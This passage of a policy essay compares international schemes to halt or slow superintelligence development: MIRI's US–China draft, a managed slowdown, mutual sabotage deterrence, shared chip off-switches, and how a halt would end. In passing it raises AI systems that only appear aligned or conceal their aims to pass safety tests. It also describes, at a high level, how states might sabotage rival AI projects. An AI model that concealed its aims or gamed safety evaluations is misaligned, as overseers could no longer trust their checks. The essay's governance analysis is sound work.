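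Supporters of a full stop object that Plan A's AI researchers might not be trustworthy. Kokotajlo says people at MIRI expect officials to approve models that only appear to be aligned, so the plan would fail before it produced any reliable help. This is a strong objection, because his own greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous system. Regulators would not have to make that decision during a full stop. Scher and colleagues think the risks might justify stopping for decades.

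Another objection is to publishing the research. One commenter on the announcement feared that someone would discover and share an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. A co-author replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if the political will existed. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could use it in secret.

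Supporters of a long stop also have to explain what people would do with the extra decades. One supporter suggested raising human intelligence first, so that wiser people could decide about superintelligence. An author replied that doing this for the whole population within 30 years would be almost impossible. That is a reason to expect a very long stop, but not to build superintelligence sooner.

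The choice between a slowdown and a halt depends largely on how long a deal could last. Kokotajlo said he might support a full stop instead if convinced that agreements could hold for decades. But Plan A might be harder to sustain than a ban, even for ten years, because it requires rivals to agree repeatedly on new limits while each publishes its research and lets the other threaten its data centres.

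### If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology

Both plans assume that superintelligence is possible and may come soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to be a "normal technology" that changes society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They argue that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile. If they are right, both a halt and Plan A would create dangerous powers to prevent something that was not going to happen.

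Plan A partly addresses the fear of concentrated power, because it allows many developers and makes their research public. But two governments would still supervise nearly all the world's AI chips. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything and none of this really matters". It would still matter, though, because countries would have set up inspections and given up commercial secrets for nothing.

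A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished that AI 2040 had explained how its plan should change if progress was slower or faster than expected. Kokotajlo says that governments should adjust the pace as they learn more. He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies before negotiating with China. One of his suggestions is to make them use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The rule would not need China's consent, and it would be a much smaller mistake than Plan A if AI proved to be an ordinary technology.

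In an essay for Forethought, Davidson explains how Plan A could even increase the danger. Companies would accumulate chips and learn about powerful algorithms that they were forbidden to use. He calls this "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed, they could use everything at once and race faster than if there had never been a deal. He notes that this matters little to someone who thinks the present race is 99% likely to end in extinction. But if the risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could cause one by adding chips.

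One alternative is to limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. The team says in a follow-up post that this would be easier to enforce than its own plan, and a commenter on the announcement estimated that it could often gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo considers it reasonable but still prefers to let the stock of chips grow, partly because the safest methods may need ten times as much computing power. He also points out that governments can destroy chips but not people's knowledge of an algorithm.

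## Restraint by threat of sabotage or by shared off-switches

In AI 2040, each government's ability to disable the other's data centres is insurance in case their deal collapses. Other proposals make this ability the main restraint on AI development. States would restrain each other by threatening sabotage or by controlling off-switches for each other's chips, and no single body could stop everyone.

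### The logic of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called restraint by threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argued against a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

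They argue that a state that built superintelligence alone could speed up all its weapons research. It might learn to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a shield against their missiles, and nuclear deterrence would then no longer protect those rivals. If the state instead lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

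They also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies can read a company's internal messages, insiders can corrupt its training data, and hackers can quietly degrade a training run. If that fails, a government can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that expects sabotage should therefore see little point in bidding for dominance. This restraint can work without a treaty as long as each side understands the situation.

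"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of a model, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. MIRI accepts this point, and its draft US–China agreement permits attacks on violators. Those attacks would enforce a published limit, whereas the threat under MAIM can work without one.

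They deny advocating attacks and compare their paper to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also presents their argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. But they go beyond forecasting when they advise states to expand their arsenals of cyberattacks on AI projects.

### Keeping the standoff stable

MAIM could easily turn into a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to keep it stable. They say each side should know the other's "escalation ladder", which runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They also want states to keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond rationally to threats.

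For the threat of sabotage to work, AI projects would have to remain easy to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They also want large data centres to be built far from cities. Scher and colleagues left the location requirement out of their draft because many data centres are already near cities, and states could probably shut them down without much harm to people nearby.

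Finally, governments need to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by an AI system that examines the code on site and reports only whether the operator is complying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests early agreements against secrecy may also be necessary, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

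With these additions, MAIM starts to need the same cooperation as a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, saying that a minimal version needs no new treaties but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to agree to inspections.

### Would a government know when to act?

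MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its main weakness is the red line, the point at which an attack becomes justified. A red line at fully automated AI research would come very late, since superintelligence might follow before a rival could respond. Companies also automate research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government has even less information to judge by.

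Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan for obtaining them circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack projects that cross the red line, yet it needs inspections to know which projects have crossed it. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail.

Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

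Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a vague threshold is harder to apply to a recursion, because it could happen inside a data centre that looked the same as before, whereas everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid.

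Another difficulty is that a victim may mistake covert sabotage for an accident. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the risk of sabotage deters even if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. But they also expect early attacks to serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line, and a rival that blames faulty hardware will not recognize the warning.

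### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. A state that launches a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying its enemy's arsenal and winning a prize worth V. If it fails, it suffers damage D from retaliation, and it pays a cost I either way. Attacking pays only if the prize is larger than:

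V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. The prize would have to be worth more than 102 if the chance of success were 50%, and more than 910 if it were 10%. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make it sensible to wait.

The model assumes that waiting offers no such safety in a race to AGI. If the leader keeps control of its system, it dominates everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone suffers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project before it succeeded. That answers the objection only if the sabotage is early and effective.

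MIRI doubts sabotage would be effective enough. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice sabotage and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. The exercises are a small sample, and their results depend on the players' assumptions.

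If sabotage only causes delay, a state may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter a rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation add that a rival loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as it would if an attack ended its project. A rival that ignores the threat at least keeps some chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They argue that threats against a recursion could push developers towards safer methods, and that a state that spent money on protecting its data centres would have less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how determined it was. These are reasonable benefits, but they would only slow the race, whereas the original paper claimed that a state seeking a monopoly must expect its rivals to disable its project before completion.

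Escalation is a more serious risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the only threat left will be missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But it adds that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

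There is some historical evidence of states holding back from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja draw a comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium after the bombing.

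Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and that clear communication under MAIM would reduce them. They are right that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare attacks anyway. But keeping data centres easy to destroy is a choice, and it would make a hasty attack based on bad intelligence more tempting.

MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could detect either more easily and would have more time to respond. The threat would then enforce something close to a halt, and the world would give up some benefits of advanced AI.

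### Sharing the switch

A remote off-switch could disable a data centre without a cyberattack or missile strike. The US–China draft would let inspectors rely on chips that the Executive Council could deactivate if it could not verify compliance. Because the Council acts by consensus, either government could block the deactivation of its own chips.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, new chips could contain locks that let them run only while several countries approve. If one country left the agreement, the others could stop its chips by withholding approval. A third option is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

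Who can abuse a shared off-switch depends on whether several countries must agree to stop a chip or to run it. If they must agree to stop it, no single country can shut down its rivals, but a group of allies can protect a cheating country by withholding consent. Requiring agreement to run the chip prevents any country from continuing alone, but it also lets any party whose approval is essential stop everyone.

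In a group of *n* countries where *k* must agree to switch a project off, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals keep it running. For a group of 20, this gives:

| Rule for switching off | Countries needed to stop a project | Refusals needed to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 1 | 20 |
| 30% of members | 6 | 15 |
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 1 |

No rule makes both kinds of abuse difficult. If one country can stop a project, it can also threaten to shut down other countries' AI services unless they lower tariffs or abandon an ally. The threat would grow stronger as hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI. If each side could shut down the other's AI, fear of retaliation would discourage such threats, but it would have less effect on a country that had few chips or whose economy used AI less. In a war, each side might rush to use its switches first.

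The "snapback" rule in the 2015 Iran deal worked somewhat like an expiring licence, because sanctions relief lapsed after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep it. Russia and China could refuse to recognise the returning sanctions, but a country could not ignore a lock inside its chips. Such a lock would make an agreement easier to enforce, but would also make a mistaken or malicious decision harder to resist.

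Today's chips could not support a shared off-switch securely, because the switch would have to withstand attempts both to disable it and to steal its key.

### An organisation with switches held by its members

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, combines shared off-switches with a powerful central organisation. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier chips into a few monitored sites. It would supervise all AI research above a compute threshold, develop advanced systems itself, and let member states use them for approved purposes. Its mandate would therefore go well beyond restraint, making it closer to MAGIC, the single laboratory proposed in 2023.

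The organisation's initial structure would follow the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s to put industries essential for war under shared control. A strong executive would make quick decisions, while governments could check it and a parliament could dismiss it. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against its misuse. It would punish violations by cutting off access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing power.

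Member states would keep separate ways to stop the organisation or one another. A large minority, perhaps 30%, could trigger remote off-switches, although the proposal also allows a threshold above 50%. A large minority could also pause AI progress against the organisation's wishes. In extreme cases, a single state could attack the organisation's sites with missiles, so the sites would be in remote places.

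This would make it harder for the organisation's director, or a country hosting one of its sites, to seize control of the world's AI. But if each country had one vote, states with almost no AI industry could shut down American and Chinese systems, which neither superpower seems likely to accept. If votes depended on computing power, the United States alone might be able to reach 30%. The missile option avoids the voting problem but is available only to well-armed states.

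Under the proposal, European countries could also press others to join by warning that they might respond to dangerous AI development with escalating measures. France and Britain could back these warnings with their nuclear forces. The warnings are meant to speed up cooperation, but a state that receives one could easily see it as an attempt to take over its AI industry.

### Compared with one central body

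MAIM gives nobody the legal right to command everyone else, and shared off-switches divide that power. A government that took over one agency or stole one key would not necessarily control the other agencies or keys. This is an advantage over a central body, especially for anyone who fears that such a body could use its power over AI to rule.

The drawback is less predictability. Under the US–China draft, a company knows that a training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Under MAIM, it may have to guess what a foreign intelligence service would consider threatening, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard some of that ambiguity as useful. Shared switches can have published rules, but a holder may still use its key for reasons unrelated to AI. A central body can hear evidence and let the accused reply before it acts, but a state planning covert sabotage has every reason to avoid a hearing.

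Weak states would probably do worst under MAIM. A country like Kenya could neither sabotage an American project nor deter an attack on its own data centres. Shared off-switches could give it more influence, but only if it held a key and a stronger country could not bully it into using or surrendering that key. A central body would protect Kenya better if Kenya had a vote and the body could rule against the great powers, as in the September 2025 version of MIRI's plan but not the November one.

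## How a halt would end

A body that can stop AI development must also decide when development may resume, and this is probably its hardest task. Inspectors can enforce a ban mostly by counting chips and computation, without judging whether a particular AI system is safe. The body has to make that judgment to approve the first exception, and must then explain why one developer may go ahead and another may not. This makes it a licensing authority, even if its founders wanted it only to enforce a ban.

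The International Whaling Commission has struggled for decades with how to end a halt. It stopped commercial whaling until scientists could work out how many whales it was safe to catch, and the ban remains even though they have since done so.

### A ban with a review date

Governments created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention to manage whaling. The convention's preamble, quoted in Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018), states its purpose as conserving whale stocks to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". By the early 1980s members could not agree on safe catch limits, partly because the data were poor, and some opposed whaling altogether. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season.

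The new clause in *The Schedule*, the commission's binding rulebook, set the limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter", so the ban would continue unless members changed it. The clause also promised a full assessment by 1990 at the latest, when members would "consider modification of this provision", but the scientists missed that deadline.

The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. He said in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science". Members accepted the method a year later, and according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994), the commission was "perhaps less than a year away" from ending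 the whaling ban.

But members had also decided that whaling could not resume without an inspection scheme. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes the next 12 years of talks, which covered observers, DNA registers, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed restarting in stages, with whaling allowed only in national waters for the first few years. Some governments objected to any link between agreeing on inspections and lifting the ban. In 2006 the negotiators reported an impasse, and the commission planned no further formal work.

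Changing a catch limit at the International Whaling Commission takes three-quarters of the votes cast. The ban on commercial whaling passed with 78% in 1982, and the rule has protected it since. In 2005, a Japanese proposal that would have lifted the ban got 23 of 52 votes, when it needed 39. A year later, a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary" passed by 33 votes to 32, but it could not change the limits. If all 89 current members voted, 67 would have to support lifting the ban, so 23 votes against would keep it in place.

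The rule also limits the ban's supporters. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed again at a meeting in Hobart that ended on 2 October 2026. At the same meeting, Grenada withdrew a resolution by Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling.

Countries that disliked the whaling ban had other ways to avoid it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged formal objections, which exempted them (SeafoodSource, *Japanese commercial whaling to resume in July*). Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and still relies on its objection. Japan dropped its objection and hunted under scientific research permits instead. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation that lets it hunt. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial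 whaling in its own waters, but ended its Antarctic hunts.

### A success that members could not undo

Conservationists consider the ban on commercial whaling a success. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) credits it with saving several great whale species from extinction and letting some populations recover. The agency, which campaigns against whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. That is about 1,100 a year, compared with an average of 29,000 a year over the twentieth century. The ban does not account for the whole drop, because whalers had already run short of whales to catch.

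Japan saw the whaling ban as a temporary measure that should have ended once whale populations could support hunting. Catch limits stayed at zero even after the scientists produced the method that members had said they lacked.

Both accounts are largely right. The whaling ban's supporters included governments that were unsure how many whales were left and governments that thought killing them was wrong. Better science could satisfy only the first group. A halt on AI would have similarly mixed support, because some people would want it mainly to protect jobs or prevent a concentration of power. Proof that superintelligence was safe might not persuade them to end the halt.

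Lifting a halt on AI calls for more caution than lifting the whaling ban, for two reasons. The whaling ban could survive a few countries ignoring it, but a single country that built superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI halt. Mistakes with AI are also harder to reverse. If a whaling quota proves too high, members can return it to zero the next season, but they cannot recall a dangerous model that people have copied. However, keeping a halt on AI too long could also do far more harm than keeping the whaling ban too long, since few people's health or income depends on whaling.

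### What the 2025 draft would require

The US–China draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting its restrictions: alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant problems; experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence; strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI; and a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power or relations between states. The draft's articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions, so they would guide the two governments without binding them.

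The first condition would be hard to meet during a halt, because researchers could build up a record only on systems that the agreement allowed, which would be much weaker than superintelligence. The agreement's technical body could test new models trained within the limits and authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. This would give it some practice at judging AI systems, but not the kind of system it would eventually have to approve.

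The fourth condition would change the job of the institution that had enforced the halt. It would then have to supervise a project that was building advanced AI, as in the 2023 plans for a single permitted laboratory.

Lifting the ban would also need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. If they disagreed, the existing limits would remain. For example, if American experts became convinced that development was safe and Chinese experts did not, China alone could keep the ban in force, and the United States would have no way to appeal. The Chinese government might sincerely doubt the evidence, but it might also fear that American companies would restart faster, or want a concession on trade or Taiwan in return for its vote.

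The veto would have limits in practice, because a frustrated United States could withdraw and China would struggle to hold it to the draft's exit terms. Smaller countries would have no vote on lifting the ban and could not realistically threaten the agreement by leaving.

Each new Council member would add another veto. If each member independently had an 80% chance of accepting the evidence, two members would both accept it 64% of the time (0.8²), and five would all accept it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Real governments would influence each other, but a larger Council would still probably find it harder to lift the ban.

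### Does the draft have an exit plan?

Some supporters of Plan A, the managed slowdown proposed in AI 2040, complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. They argue that the agreement would slow the safety research needed to end the halt, because researchers learn more from studying capable models and can use those models as assistants.

Defenders of the draft answer that it creates a body with the power to change the rules once someone produces a credible safety case. They think that anything more specific would be guesswork and that future officials will know more. Safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask for it, and the body could have independent experts check the request. The critics reply that a body that approved development this way would be running something like Plan A anyway.

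The draft's timetable partly supports the critics. Its fifth stage is for solving alignment and the social problems that superintelligence might cause. The sixth, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", is a single sentence in which the world applies the solutions it has found. The draft thus has a procedure for ending the halt but does not explain in detail how the world would reach the point where it could use that procedure. Plan A is more specific about this, but it depends on regulators correctly judging the AI systems that would do the safety research.

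Scher and colleagues also acknowledge a worse ending. If leaders believed that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they did, the halt would end because trust had failed, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems.

### Could a short pause become indefinite?

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that even a pause meant to be short might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a legal restriction on advanced AI that would have no predictable end date and would delay the technology's spread by more than ten years.

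His main reason was the burden of proof. An AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely, so he saw no way to prove a new system safe. If ending a pause required such proof, he doubted that developers could provide it within decades. He also thought a longer pause would be more dangerous to end, because unused computing power would accumulate and developers could then make a sudden leap. Governments that foresaw this might keep extending the pause. The US–China draft would reduce the leap by restricting research on algorithms and chip design, but factories could keep making chips.

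Some past restrictions on technology were temporary, and others lasted. Matthew Barnett noted that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the moratorium may have mostly revived an old policy. Barnett also cited the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which the 1963 test ban treaty later made law, although the moratorium had already collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

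He considered an indefinite pause worse than a short one, because it would delay medical and economic progress and might need oppressive global enforcement. He preferred measures such as compulsory insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting a global police state to maintain it. Another argued that a pause need not stop safety research, and that experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned how to make them safe. This reader wanted strict oversight of all other AI to continue indefinitely, and thought it foolhardy to go without a "stop button" just because it might prove unnecessary. Matthew Barnett said he could accept lasting rules that prevented dangerous AI, but he said a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends.

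The second reply is stronger because it replaces a single decision to end the pause with many smaller approvals. But it depends on a licensing authority that can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. If nobody can, the approvals will never come and Matthew Barnett's prediction will be right, though the people who wanted the halt would say it was working as intended.

### Choosing what happens when members disagree

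An agreement can end in several ways, and each favours someone if its members disagree.

| Rule | Result of a deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| No end date, with a vote to lift | The ban continues | Any group large enough to block lifting |
| Fixed expiry date | The ban ends | Governments that want to restart, especially those with the most chips |
| Regular votes to renew | The ban ends at the next vote | Any group large enough to block renewal |
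| Stated technical tests | The testers decide | Whoever chooses the testers |
| Public consent | The ban continues | Governments that can shape public opinion, and the most reluctant public |

If the United States and China must both agree to lift a ban, either can keep it in place by refusing, but if both must agree to renew it, either can end it by refusing. Whether a ban continues or lapses by default may therefore matter more than the size of the majority required.

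A fixed end date would reassure governments that feared a permanent halt, but it would also let a company prepare to race as soon as the halt ended. A date also doesn't guarantee that a halt will end. In 1989 the whaling commission agreed that its ban in the Indian Ocean would last until 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise", according to its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989). In 2011 the commission's rulebook still contained the ban, with no expiry date.

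Renewal votes make supporters of a ban defend it periodically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide by majority, after 25 years, how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make later renewals depend on progress towards disarmament. Renewal would be riskier for AI, because a government could let a halt lapse during an unrelated dispute, and developers might train a dangerous model before members could restore the halt.

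Technical tests would tie the decision to end a halt to safety, but not if members could add conditions after the tests were passed, as the whaling commission did. An agreement could end the ban automatically when a system met the standard, but developers would then have a strong reason to train systems to pass, and a system that concealed its aims might also pass. If governments had to confirm the result, each would regain its veto. Members could reduce disputes by agreeing on the tests and testers beforehand, but nobody yet knows what tests would be good enough.

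The October 2025 statement asks for public consent as well as scientific consensus. Public consent would give people outside the two governments some influence, but it is hard to decide whose consent should count. A worldwide majority would give great weight to China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people. If every country's public had to agree, the most fearful one could keep the ban in place for everyone. The Chinese government could also censor the debate and report whatever result it preferred, which would in effect give it a second veto.

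## What states would have to trust

A government that joined a halt would have to trust its rivals to keep their promises, and the staff of the body that ran the halt to report honestly and protect the secrets they saw. It would also have to trust the states that led the body to use it only against dangerous AI, and the body itself to judge the danger correctly, both when it set the limits and when it lifted them.

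A government can trust some of these and not others, and a measure that builds trust in one place can reduce it elsewhere. American intelligence helped UNSCOM detect Iraqi violations, but it also gave other governments more reason to ask whom the inspectors worked for. MIRI replaced its proposed fifteen-member council with one made up of the United States and China, which reassured those two countries but gave others less reason to trust it.

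States would have to trust the body's judgement of risk. A government could be sure that every rival was complying and every inspector was honest, and still think that the ban was pointless or that its limit was too loose to prevent disaster. Staffing makes this trust harder to establish. People who want to spend their careers preventing superintelligence will mostly be people who fear it, so a sceptical government may doubt that they would ever call it safe. If the staff were former AI developers, governments might worry that they would call it safe too soon.

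The table gives a rough judgement of where each design needs trust and what it offers instead.

| Design | Needs most trust in | Needs little trust in | Offers in place of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Rivals, who report their own chips | Staff, since there is no agency at first | Published limits and a right to leave on six months' notice |
| MAGIC (2023) | The laboratory's staff, the powers behind it and its judgement of safety | Rivals' own laboratories, which may not do advanced work | A share of the benefits |
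| Conditional treaty (2024) | Rivals, and the judgement of their safety institutes | A central staff, since governments act at home | No sacrifice until tests find a danger |
| Fifteen-member agency (September 2025) | The agency's staff and the council's judgement | The United States and China, which other members could outvote | Majority votes and inspections |
| Two-power coalition (November 2025) | The United States and China, and their judgement of risk | A central staff, which either power can overrule | Inspections, and a veto and independent intelligence for the two leaders |
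| Plan A (2026) | The two leaders' judgement of a safe pace | Inspectors' reports, since the research is public | Open research and the means to destroy each other's new data centres |
| Mutual sabotage (2025) | Rivals' judgement of when to attack | A central staff, since there is none | The threat of sabotage |
| Shared off-switches | Whoever holds the keys, and the security of the switch | Rivals' promises | The power to stop a rival's chips |

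Most of the substitutes protect a state against its rivals. Only the conditional treaty, which depends on test results, and Plan A, which opens the evidence to outside scientists, do much to protect it against misjudging the danger.

### A halting game

How far a state needs to trust its rival depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states have promised to halt, and each secretly decides whether to keep its promise. A mutual halt is worth 5 to each state, winning the race is worth 10, and falling behind is worth 0. In a catastrophe, each loses 100. If both race, each wins half the time. Let *r* be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and *q* the chance that the rival cheats unseen.

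| | Rival halts | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 5 | −100*r* |
| Race | 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* | 5(1 − *r*) − 100*r* |

A state can weigh each column by its probability and compare the results. If it thinks that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it gets:

Halting: 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*

Racing: −1(1 − *q*) − 5.5*q* = −1 − 4.5*q*

Halting is better when 5 − 15*q* is greater than −1 − 4.5*q*, which means that 10.5*q* must be less than 6. The state should therefore keep its promise as long as the chance of unseen cheating is below about 57%. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the figures change to:

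Halting: 5(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 5 − 10*q*

Racing: 4.5(1 − *q*) − 0.25*q* = 4.5 − 4.75*q*

Now 5.25*q* must be less than 0.5, so the state should halt only if the chance of unseen cheating is below about 10%. Halving the estimated danger has cut the chance of cheating the state can tolerate to a sixth of what it was. If the risk is below about 4.5%, the state does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will halt.

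Shared belief in the danger can therefore greatly reduce the need for verification. Suppose inspectors would miss a secret project 60% of the time. If both governments put the risk at 10%, neither wants to cheat while it expects the other to comply, so weak inspections may be enough. But if one of them puts the risk at 2%, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 7.8 to it, while halting is worth only 5. The other government knows this and faces a 60% chance that the cheating would go undetected, so it should race too, even though it is convinced of the danger. Better inspectors could lower that 60%, but they could not find out what the sceptical government really believes or change its mind.

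The results depend heavily on the values assigned to each outcome. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a state that trusted its rival to halt would do the same at any risk above about 0.5%. Someone who includes the loss of all future generations might choose an even larger figure. But a government that expected great benefits from AI might value a mutual halt at only 3. It would then prefer an open race to a mutual halt at any risk below 1.9%, and would have no reason to sign.

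Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. States also differ in how far ahead they are, how much the winner gains over the loser and how predictable the race is. For two equal states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, the formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | Stable outcome |
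|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects |

At a 10% risk, the halting game corresponds to the middle row. A state certain its rival will cheat expects −10 from halting and −5.5 from racing, so mutual suspicion can start a race that neither side wants. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust". They also describe an uneven case in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races to catch up.

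Their paper argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but its model fits a careful slowdown better than a ban. In the model, if two states both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and does so safely. If a state pauses while an equal rival races, it still wins about 18% of the time in the case above. Neither outcome could happen under a real halt, so the model makes pausing look more attractive than a real halt would be.

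Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the cost of catastrophe, and leave differing beliefs to later work. They argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high, and cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up. Most of this evidence concerns scientists, the public and the governments of 2023 and 2024. In September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI a hoax (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

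Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a separate model of two competing companies. In their model, a low risk of disaster leads to perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out. At levels in between, either racing or restraint is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if each company learns about the other's internal AI models only once the other deploys them. This is a reason for a halt to cover systems that companies have built but not released.

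### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A halt would depend most on the governments of the United States and China. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

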